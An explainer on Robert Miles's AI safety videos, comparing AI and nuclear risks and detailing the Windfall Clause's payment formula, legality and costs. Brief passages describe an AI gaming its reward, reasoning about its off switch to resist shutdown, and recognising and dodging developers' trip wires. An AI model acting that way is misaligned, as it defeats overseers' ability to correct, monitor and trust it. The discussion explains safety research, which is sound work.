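# Robert Miles's videos on AI governance: the Windfall Clause and the comparison with nuclear risks

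## Robert Miles's channel and its coverage of policy

Robert Miles is a British science communicator who makes YouTube videos about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the videos explain technical research to viewers with no background in it. Two deal with policy. "Are AI Risks like Nuclear Risks?" compares the dangers of AI with those of nuclear science. "Sharing the Benefits of AI: The Windfall Clause" presents an idea from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits.

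Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. As he told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025), he decided as an undergraduate that machines with human-level general intelligence would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He started a PhD because research seemed the obvious way to help. He also began appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, to talk about this danger, which academic computer scientists were mostly ignoring. The videos did well, and he left the PhD unfinished and opened his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety. He recalls that it had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views, because Computerphile's audience followed him. By March 2024 it had 145,000 subscribers, and the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024) called it the most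 popular video series on AI alignment.

### Alignment and AI governance

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles explained why the problem gets worse as systems become more general. DeepMind's AlphaGo beats any human at Go, but it deals only with the board, so people who dislike its behaviour can turn it off and adjust it. A system that acts in the wider world can also reason about its off switch, and an attempt to turn it off becomes something like an opponent's move.

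AI governance means the laws, institutions, agreements and company commitments that shape how AI is built and who gains from it. In 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI, worked on the Windfall Clause, antitrust law, national security, corporate patents and China's AI policy, according to its annual report.

Solving alignment would leave the governance questions open. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which could be a company, a government or a single owner. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would make the owner richer and more powerful, whatever the effect on everyone else. In *The Windfall Clause*, a talk with the same title as the report, O'Keefe said that advanced AI could bring enormous gains but that nothing guarantees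 they will be distributed well.

### How Miles picks and explains a subject

Miles told Clearer Thinking that a video is worth making only if it will be the best one on its topic. If he would send a curious friend to somebody else's video, he sees no reason to make his own. He admitted that this rule leads him to work slowly, abandon projects halfway and publish irregularly, which is a poor strategy on a site that favours frequent uploads.

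He can afford this because his income comes from grants and from viewers who pay through the subscription site Patreon, not from YouTube. He regards advertising as the root of bad science coverage on television and YouTube, since it rewards only audience size. He thinks science communicators overestimate how much they have to simplify. In his conversation with Shapira, he said that the core ideas of AI safety are not complicated, and that an explainer can simplify a great deal without saying anything false. He credited his skill to practice, much of it spent answering strangers' questions on Reddit and noticing where they got bored or lost.

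Miles chose video because he thinks it is neglected. In his view, people who learned an argument from a blog post or a video tend to cite the book it came from, because the book sounds better. Books therefore get too much credit and video too little, so people with something to explain neglect video. He told Clearer Thinking that anyone who makes videos instead has to accept some loss of status.

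Miles was less satisfied with the videos' effect on viewers, who enjoyed them and then went on with their lives, so he set up an online community for his Patreon supporters. A bot named Stampy posts questions from his YouTube comments there, members draft answers, and other members vote on the drafts with "stamps". Stamps count for more when they come from members whose own answers have earned many stamps. This definition is circular, but a computer can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations once Miles fixes the weight of his own judgement at one. When a draft has enough weighted stamps, the bot posts it as a reply on YouTube.

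The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-run future, gave Miles $60,000. The fund manager Oliver Habryka explained the grant in its report *September 2020* (2020), praising Miles for presenting alignment as a computer science problem and keeping it out of political quarrels. He guessed that more than 15% of the people who had discovered alignment in the previous year might have done so through the channel. He also saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the field to grow just then, since a rush of newcomers could spread bad ideas and make the field harder to coordinate.

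Later estimates of the channel's reach are rough. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Abramovitch found about $300,000 in grants from the Long-Term Future Fund over three years and guessed that the channel had cost $1 million in total over ten. He compared this with an estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing, which comes to about half an hour per dollar. The viewing figure assumes that people watch a third of each video, and Miles had not yet supplied his own numbers. Abramovitch also asked people in the field to name AI safety YouTubers. Nearly all of them named Miles first, and a few said that they owed their careers partly to him. On that basis, Abramovitch weighted Miles's audience three times as heavily as that of Rational Animations, an animated channel that Miles narrates. Another video maker objected that Miles comes to mind first because he started earliest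 and shows his face. That seems to explain the name recognition, but not why some people credit him with helping their careers.

### The two policy videos

Policy is a minor topic on the channel. Its best-known material covers ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, and a series of videos works through the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A July 2025 copy of YouTube listings, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, includes an 18-minute introduction to the field, a video on ten reasons people give for ignoring it, and a 24-minute video of career advice from earlier that year. The Windfall Clause video and the comparison with nuclear risks are exceptions. The Windfall Clause video is the more unusual of the two because it deals with the profits of AI companies and hardly depends on how AI systems work.

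Miles had connections to FHI, whose report on the Windfall Clause his video explains. According to his biography on the podcast site Machine Ethics, he helps research organisations communicate their work, including FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Long-Term Future Fund gave its 2020 grant partly for "communication and media support" to such organisations, and Habryka mentioned that Miles was already helping some of them make videos about their ideas.

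No public source shows whether FHI commissioned the video, paid for it or advised on the script. FHI's web page for the report by O'Keefe and colleagues has the words "watch this short video", as does GovAI's page for *The Windfall Clause*, but neither names the person who made it. The list of public work in GovAI's 2020 annual report includes podcasts, talks and newspaper articles but no video by Miles. This is weak evidence, since the video may be later than 2020. It seems fairest to treat the video as the work of someone on good terms with the institute, and so not as an outside review of its proposal.

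### From technical questions to political ones

As the industry grew, Miles showed less of the restraint that Habryka had praised in 2020. In early 2023, days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, he voiced fears on Computerphile of an arms race in AI development. The newsletter writer lethalintelligence wrote in *Curb your AI safety* that the worst of those fears seemed to have come true by 2025. A race is a governance problem even when every company wants to be careful, because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

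By 2025 Miles described his work as "a little bit more political, but small p political". He told Shapira that technical questions still interested him most, but that they were possibly no longer the most useful thing to talk about, because the outcome now depended more on what people do. By "political" he meant, in practice, videos that explain why an argument he keeps hearing is wrong.

The change comes from separating how hard the technical problem is from how well humanity will respond to it, two questions that people often confuse. He is fairly optimistic about the technical problem, more so than MIRI, but has no settled view on the response. He expects things to turn out fine if humanity makes all the right choices and disaster if it ignores the problem. He would not put the probability of catastrophe more precisely than between 10% and 90%, and he said that most of the spread came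 from not knowing what people will do. The estimate also affects the risk itself, since a public convinced that the danger was high would act to reduce it. He joked that his view of politics swings with his blood sugar and how much he has slept. He had also told Shapira that he is much less coherent when he cannot write and edit his words first, so these remarks deserve less weight than a scripted video.

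Miles was firmer about the burden of proof. If the engineers on a skyscraper were arguing over whether it had a 3% or an 80% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, he said, they would be having the wrong argument. In his view, anyone building something that can kill many people should have a coherent technical case that it will not, and the only remaining risk should be a mistake in that case. Shapira replied that there must be some level, perhaps one in 10,000, at which most people could stop worrying. Miles did not know where the line should fall, or what standard bridge builders use. His argument does not depend on a number, because his complaint is that AI developers have no such case.

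Miles said the leaders of AI companies think they are building a god and see a double-digit chance that success would drive humanity extinct, "and they are doing it anyway". He still wanted some safety-minded people to take jobs at these companies and influence them from inside. Shapira disagreed, arguing that their presence makes a reckless business look responsible. The dispute also matters for the Windfall Clause, which relies on a promise from the same companies.

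Miles also returned to nuclear weapons in the interview. Many people now laugh at Cold War fears because a large-scale nuclear war never happened. He thinks that those who were sure of doom were wrong, but that those who called the risk unacceptably high "were absolutely right". As evidence, he cited the Soviet officers Vasily Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. He made a similar argument about the millennium bug, the date fault that threatened older software in the year 2000, saying that little went wrong because people became alarmed and repaired the critical systems. The two cases support different lessons, however, because the software repairs were a deliberate programme to fix a known fault, whereas the outcomes in 1962 and 1983 depended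 heavily on which officer was on duty.

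## The comparison between AI risks and nuclear risks

People compare AI with nuclear technology for two reasons. Some are thinking of accidents, because both technologies can go wrong on any scale from one laboratory to the whole planet. Others ask whether the treaties and inspections that limited nuclear weapons could also limit AI. Miles's video "Are AI Risks like Nuclear Risks?" makes most sense as a contribution to the discussion of accidents, because he made it in 2017, when he was explaining accident research to his viewers.

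### Small accidents and large ones

AI researchers at the time disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled how often speakers insisted that talks should deal only with short-term issues. A comparison with nuclear science suggests a way out of that dispute. The following version is a reconstruction from the video's title and from the paper that Miles was presenting that year, and his own wording may differ:

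1. Nuclear science carries dangers of very different sizes, from a fatal dose of radiation in one laboratory to a war that could kill much of humanity.
2. AI does too, from a robot that breaks something to a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal across the world.
3. Small and large dangers in the same field can share causes.
4. Research into a shared cause can reduce several dangers at once, so researchers need not choose between near and distant ones.

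The argument depends mostly on the claim about shared causes, which is only partly true of nuclear science. Technicians use measurements of how neutrons multiply to judge how close a lump of plutonium is to a chain reaction, and weapons designers use them to predict the size of an explosion. But a government cannot use them to predict whether its rival will attack. If AI is similar, research on accidents will help with systems that misbehave but do little about people who misuse them or states that race to build them.

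### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

This reconstruction is based on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. Miles presented the paper in a nine-minute Computerphile episode on 16 June 2017, according to TheTVDB's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020).

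Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge from a machine learning system when its designers choose the wrong objective function (the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training), take too little care over the learning process, or make some other error in building the system. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. The researchers supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics but left those subjects to others.

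They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
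- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

Side effects show why such problems are harder than they look. Suppose a robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The vase doesn't affect the robot's score, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves even a little time. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase. But the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

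A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room. If $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start and $s_i$ its state after $i$ steps, the robot's score becomes

$$\text{score} = \text{points for the task} - \lambda \, d(s_i, s_0),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two states are and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot now has a reason to spare the vase. It also has a reason to stop anyone else from moving a chair, because that raises the penalty too.

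Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the future under the robot's plan with a different baseline, the future in which the robot does nothing. Changes that would have happened anyway mostly cancel out because they occur in both futures. But doing nothing is not always harmless, since a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measure of distance is also a problem, because a spinning fan counts as either a constant feature or a never-ending series of changes, depending on how the designer describes the room.

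"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers some hope for a general solution to harmful side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different tasks, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so a system might learn what counts as damage in one job and apply that in another. The paper suggests starting with simulated rooms full of vases, with a new layout in every trial. It also argues that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and predicts that the same problems will matter more as systems become more capable and autonomous. This is close to the view that one line of research can address both near and distant concerns.

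One of their own examples suggests the opposite. They discussed penalising a robot for its "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. A button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings, pressed and not pressed, so it adds at most one bit of empowerment and would incur only a small penalty. A safety measure that works well for vases can therefore fail to guard against a catastrophe.

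### Three nuclear cases

On 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, how close a plutonium core could come to a chain reaction. He was lowering a half-shell of beryllium, which reflects neutrons back into the core, and using the blade of a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the core went critical, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself. Slotin pulled the shell away, but he died of radiation sickness nine days later. The same core had killed his colleague Harry Daghlian in 1945, after he dropped a metal brick on it. After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a safe distance.

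The AI counterpart would be a system that hurts someone or destroys something during testing. The comparison is good in one respect, since the process that killed Slotin also powers a bomb, and understanding it helped with both. However, Slotin's core was a single object in a single room, and plutonium is scarce and hard to make. A company can copy a trained AI system onto thousands of machines, along with any fault the testers missed. The physicists could also measure how close they were to a critical mass, which has no equivalent in AI testing.

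The second case is a catastrophe that physicists ruled out. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first explosions. They found that, even with assumptions that favoured fusion, the hot gas would lose more energy as radiation at each temperature than the fusing nitrogen would release, so any burning would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

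An AI developer could in principle produce a similar argument before training or releasing a powerful system. Miles later asked for something like it when he told Shapira that developers should have a technical case for safety. The atmosphere calculation is a good model of the answer people would like about AI, but it does not supply a method for finding one. The physicists could use known laws to set an upper limit on the reaction, but no known law limits what a trained system will do. Engineers write the training procedure, and the system's behaviour emerges from training. The description of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, expresses this as the difference between things that are "grown" and things that are "crafted".

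Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, shows how such a calculation can fail. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on that reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had far more material to fuse than they had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year.

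Castle Bravo is probably the closest of these cases to what AI researchers fear, because competent physicists left a reaction out of their model of a powerful device. The AI counterpart is a system with an ability or tendency that its developers' tests did not reveal. AI researchers are worse off than the physicists, though, because they have no short list of reactions to complete. The physicists could identify the missing reaction, measure it and correct their later predictions, and the amount of lithium in the bomb limited the error.

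All three cases also differ from AI in that a bomb has no goals. The speaker in *AGI Safety*, a 2023 talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that a rogue leader might launch nuclear weapons or a false alarm might set off a war, but rogue AI could do harm by disregarding instructions even if nobody meant to misuse it. Amodei and colleagues identified the same difficulty with "trip wires", which are weaknesses that developers plant and that a well-behaved system would leave alone. The developers stop the system if it exploits one. Unlike radiation, which can't evade an alarm on purpose, a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do something less obvious.

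Research on small accidents is a limited guide to preventing large ones, because a method that works on a weak system may fail as a result of the system becoming stronger. Small accidents are still a sensible place to start, since they are available for study and some of their causes, such as a badly chosen objective, do not depend on scale.

### Nuclear arms control as a model

The case for borrowing from arms control starts with the similar pressures that AI and nuclear technology put on governments. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses, and that it could shorten the time for military decisions, strengthen cyberattacks and push states into an arms race. Nuclear policy experts have spent their careers on such problems, and the history of arms control offers several models with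 very different records.

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious proposal. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

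A similar plan for AI would face the same kind of dispute over who gives up what, and when. The United States leads in AI chips and intends to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China would have good reason to see an offer of joint control as a way to preserve that lead.

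The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a narrower task and more success. States keep their reactors, and inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons. They can do this because the material can be measured, and the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that work on superintelligence would eventually need a similar body.

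Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Few companies can make them, and the largest training runs need huge numbers of them in buildings that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and check how developers use them. But a developer can rent chips in another country, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to overseas data centres, as AsiaOne reported. Inspectors would also learn little from chip counts about a system that already exists, since anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less hardware than its training required.

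Critics think the differences outweigh the similarities. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to stop. It recommends that policymakers concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour and learn from efforts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), experts said that states developed nuclear technology and controlled it tightly, whereas private companies drive AI research and no international mechanism governs it. They added that the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons are certain and comparatively well understood.

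The argument from diffusion is strong against any attempt to control AI in general, but weaker against limits on the most expensive training runs, which only a few companies can afford. The lack of an international mechanism also does not prove much, because the IAEA was founded twelve years after the first bomb.

In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, raises a different objection to the comparison, that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. This is a warning about how governments might react to the comparison, so it would apply even if AI were as dangerous as the signatories believed.

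That warning matters most for deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain decisive superiority in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

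The scheme needs no treaty and little trust, the two things that Baruch could not secure for his plan. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A government would have to sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, relying on intelligence about what was happening inside a data centre. There is no clear line between a bid for dominance and the next commercial model, so a government could start a war over a project it had misread. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, but they require the cooperation that the scheme is meant to make unnecessary.

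### Talks between the United States and China

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk and announced some general principles. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under the previous US administration. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. The summit formally launched a dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved, according to *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026). The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

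The summit's most practical result was a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also mentions an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system in one country damaged a network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack, though the channel would not prevent such accidents.

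Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails" for AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that selects a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

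Even on the broader reading, the promise covers only how armed forces use AI. It doesn't limit how powerful a system a company may train or give anyone the right to inspect a data centre. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, which is easier to believe because the promise doesn't require either side to give up its place in the race. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with import duties and the future of their tariff truce still unsettled.

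## What the Windfall Clause would oblige a company to do

Miles's other policy video, "Sharing the Benefits of AI: The Windfall Clause", is about who keeps the money that AI earns, which none of the agreements between Washington and Beijing addresses. Its argument, again reconstructed from the title and the underlying report, is roughly as follows. Advanced AI could make one company richer than any in history. Nobody knows yet which company that will be, so each can promise to give away part of the fortune at little cost today. If enough of them do, the rest of humanity gets a share whichever company becomes rich.

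This is a fair summary, but it leaves out most of what a company's lawyers would ask: how much the company would owe, who would receive the money, and whether directors may lawfully agree to the clause. It also omits the doubts that O'Keefe and colleagues expressed in *The Windfall Clause*, where they wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause and offered their payment formula only as a "proof of concept".

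### From a principle to a contract

The idea goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligent machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested a "windfall clause" as one way for a company to follow this principle. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity in equal shares. Companies could begin with a voluntary moral commitment, which governments might later write into laws and treaties. Bostrom suggested a similar rule for states, under which a country that produced more than, for example, 90% of the world's output would share out the excess.

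O'Keefe said in his talk, *The Windfall Clause*, that his project served the common good principle. He and his colleagues outlined a contract based on Bostrom's suggestion. It is between a signatory, a company that builds or uses AI, and a distributor, which receives the signatory's donations and spends them or hands them out. The donations come out of the signatory's profits, meaning its income before tax, and become large once those profits pass the windfall threshold, about 1% of gross world product (the world's total output in a year).

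The shorter paper version of *The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall differently, as profits that a company could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. But the payment formula counts all the profits of the company and its subsidiaries, so a signatory would owe the same on profits from oil as on profits from AI. This makes the clause easier to apply, since nobody has to decide which profits came from AI.

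American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return. A distributor could do this by agreeing to publicise the company's donations or set up charitable programmes. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a promise to donate would bind the company even if it received nothing in return, because the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception for promises to charities. Courts in California and New York are stricter and require that someone has acted on the promise, but the work of setting up a distributor should satisfy them.

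The clause affects profits much as a tax does, but a company chooses whether to sign, and the money can go anywhere in the world, whereas governments spend most tax revenue on their own citizens. A signatory would still owe its ordinary taxes.

A typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, voluntarily gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings and can stop whenever it likes. *The Windfall Clause* gives an example of how waiting until after a windfall to arrange a donation can fail. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention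 to the size of the profits. A contract with an independent distributor would have settled the donation before there were large profits to hide.

Personal pledges commit a company's owners but not the company itself. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the promise isn't binding. The Founders Pledge is closer to the Windfall Clause, since it legally commits technology entrepreneurs to give away a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Under the Windfall Clause, the company itself would give the money away before it reached any shareholder, including those who never pledged anything.

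### The windfall function

The windfall function sets the amount owed. O'Keefe and colleagues used brackets like an income tax's, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profits |
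|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

Their main example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expected gross world product to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company's profits are about 1.9% of the world economy, which puts it in the third bracket:

- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
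- It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion.
- It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. The company keeps over $4.5 trillion before tax.

O'Keefe and colleagues judged their function by six criteria, the first of which is transparency. Anyone can check the amount owed from the company's published accounts and an estimate of gross world product from a body such as the World Bank, which leaves little to argue about in court.

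The second, scale-sensitivity, is why the clause measures profits against the world economy. A trillion dollars was about 1.2% of gross world product in 2018, so Bostrom's fixed ceiling was close to the later threshold, but in a much larger economy a trillion dollars might be an unremarkable profit. The drawback is that a larger economy also reduces what a company owes on a given profit. The OECD forecast did not allow for advanced AI, which could make the whole economy much bigger. If gross world product in 2060 were $536 trillion, twice the forecast, the same $5 trillion would fall just short of 1% and the company would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth as much. The rule works as intended if the rest of the world shares in the growth, but if the extra output goes mostly to a few other companies, each of them may stay below the threshold while most people gain little.

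Adequacy means that the payments should be large enough for the problems they are meant to address, such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality, which is why the rate jumps to 20% at the windfall threshold. The competitiveness criterion favors lower payments, because a signatory that gives away too much may have to cut its investment and lose ground to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that only extremely successful companies would owe much. The 20% rate is also slightly below the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%, though the company would pay both.

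The fifth criterion, incentive alignment, requires that a company always be better off earning more. Bostrom's version fails it because shareholders would keep nothing above the ceiling and would have no reason to exceed it. Under the brackets, they keep at least half of every additional dollar, before tax. The total owed also rises without a jump. If a 20% rate instead applied to all profits once a company passed the threshold, the bill in the $268 trillion economy would leap from $24 billion to $536 billion at the threshold, and the company would have a reason to keep its profits below that point.

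The final criterion is pre-windfall commitment, meaning small payments that begin well before a windfall. The 1% bracket requires such payments, at about the rate large American companies already donate. A company that has paid small sums for years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The distributor also gains experience in spending the money while the amounts are too small to cause much conflict.

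### Where the largest technology companies stand

No technology company would have owed anything under the clause in 2018. O'Keefe and colleagues put the profits of Apple, then the most profitable technology company, at about 0.06% of gross world product. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm they found above 0.1%, and they found no company in history that had reached 1%. They used Apple's profit after tax, $59.5 billion, although they defined profits as income before tax. Before tax, Apple made about $73 billion, or 0.085% of gross world product, which is still in the 0% bracket.

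Technology companies have since left that bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the most profitable of them in 2025, making about $159 billion before tax, or 0.136% of gross world product. The International Monetary Fund put gross world product that year at about $117 trillion, so payments would begin on profits above $117 billion. As a signatory, Alphabet would have owed 1% of the $42 billion above that line, or about $420 million. Part of its profit came from gains on stakes in other companies, but its operating profit of about $129 billion alone would have crossed the line. Apple also crossed it, with about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year.

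These sums are trivial for such companies, and their profits are still far below a windfall. Alphabet would have needed a profit of about $1.17 trillion, more than seven times what it made. But if the companies had signed in 2020, the trial period that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted would already have begun.

### What the promise costs when a company makes it

A promise to give away half a trillion dollars a year is arguably cheap for a company to make, because the company will probably never have to pay and any payment is decades away. *The Windfall Clause* illustrates this with a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, an estimate O'Keefe and colleagues considered optimistic. The company owes $488.12 billion every year forever if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails.

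Money due in the future costs less today because the company can invest it in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a discount rate of 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital, and calculated

$$\sum_{t=41}^{\infty} 488.12 \times (1-0.1)^t \approx 64.9 \text{ billion dollars},$$

where $t$ is the number of years after 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives their published expected cost of $649 million.

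The formula is slightly off. If money grows by 10% a year, a dollar due next year costs $1/1.1$ dollars today, or about 91 cents. Multiplying by 0.9 makes it 90 cents, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 11.1%. The gap is small for one year but grows over four decades. At exactly 10%, the calculation is

$$\sum_{t=41}^{\infty} \frac{488.12}{1.1^t} \approx 107.9 \text{ billion dollars},$$

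and the expected cost is about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues compared their result with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences donated in 2015, the most of any company that year. They concluded that the clause would cost about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. With the corrected figure of $1.08 billion, it would cost 2.6 times as much. However, they were comparing the clause's cost for all time with one year of Gilead's donations. At a 10% rate, $1.08 billion today is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever, so the clause still looks cheaper than Gilead's annual giving.

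The estimate depends much more on the 1% chance and the wait until 2060 than on the slip in the formula. If a company with the same prospects signed in 2026, the wait would be seven years shorter and the expected cost would be about $2.1 billion. If its chance of success were 10%, the expected cost would be $21 billion. The promise costs little for a company that will probably never earn a windfall, and more as its chance of earning one rises.

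### Whether directors may sign

The low expected cost also matters legally because directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, courts there do not second-guess an honest business decision merely because it turned out badly or its benefits are hard to measure. Donations can pass this test by winning goodwill from customers, employees and governments. O'Keefe said in his talk, *The Windfall Clause*, that shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven cases and lost all of them.

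Delaware also requires gifts to be "reasonable". Its courts take guidance from federal tax law, which let companies deduct donations of up to 10% of their taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. The one relevant Delaware case they found, Sullivan v. Hammer, concerned donations to a museum. The parties disagreed over whether the gift came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was right. Payments under the Windfall Clause could exceed the 10% guideline. The $488 billion payment in the main example is 9.8% of pre-tax profits, but a company whose profits reached 10% of gross world product would owe about 18%.

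O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compared it with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 investors valued Facebook at $100 million, and later that year the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options on a large block of shares. He used them in 2012 and 2013, paying six cents a share, and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the grant was lawful, and nobody in 2005 knew what the shares would be worth.

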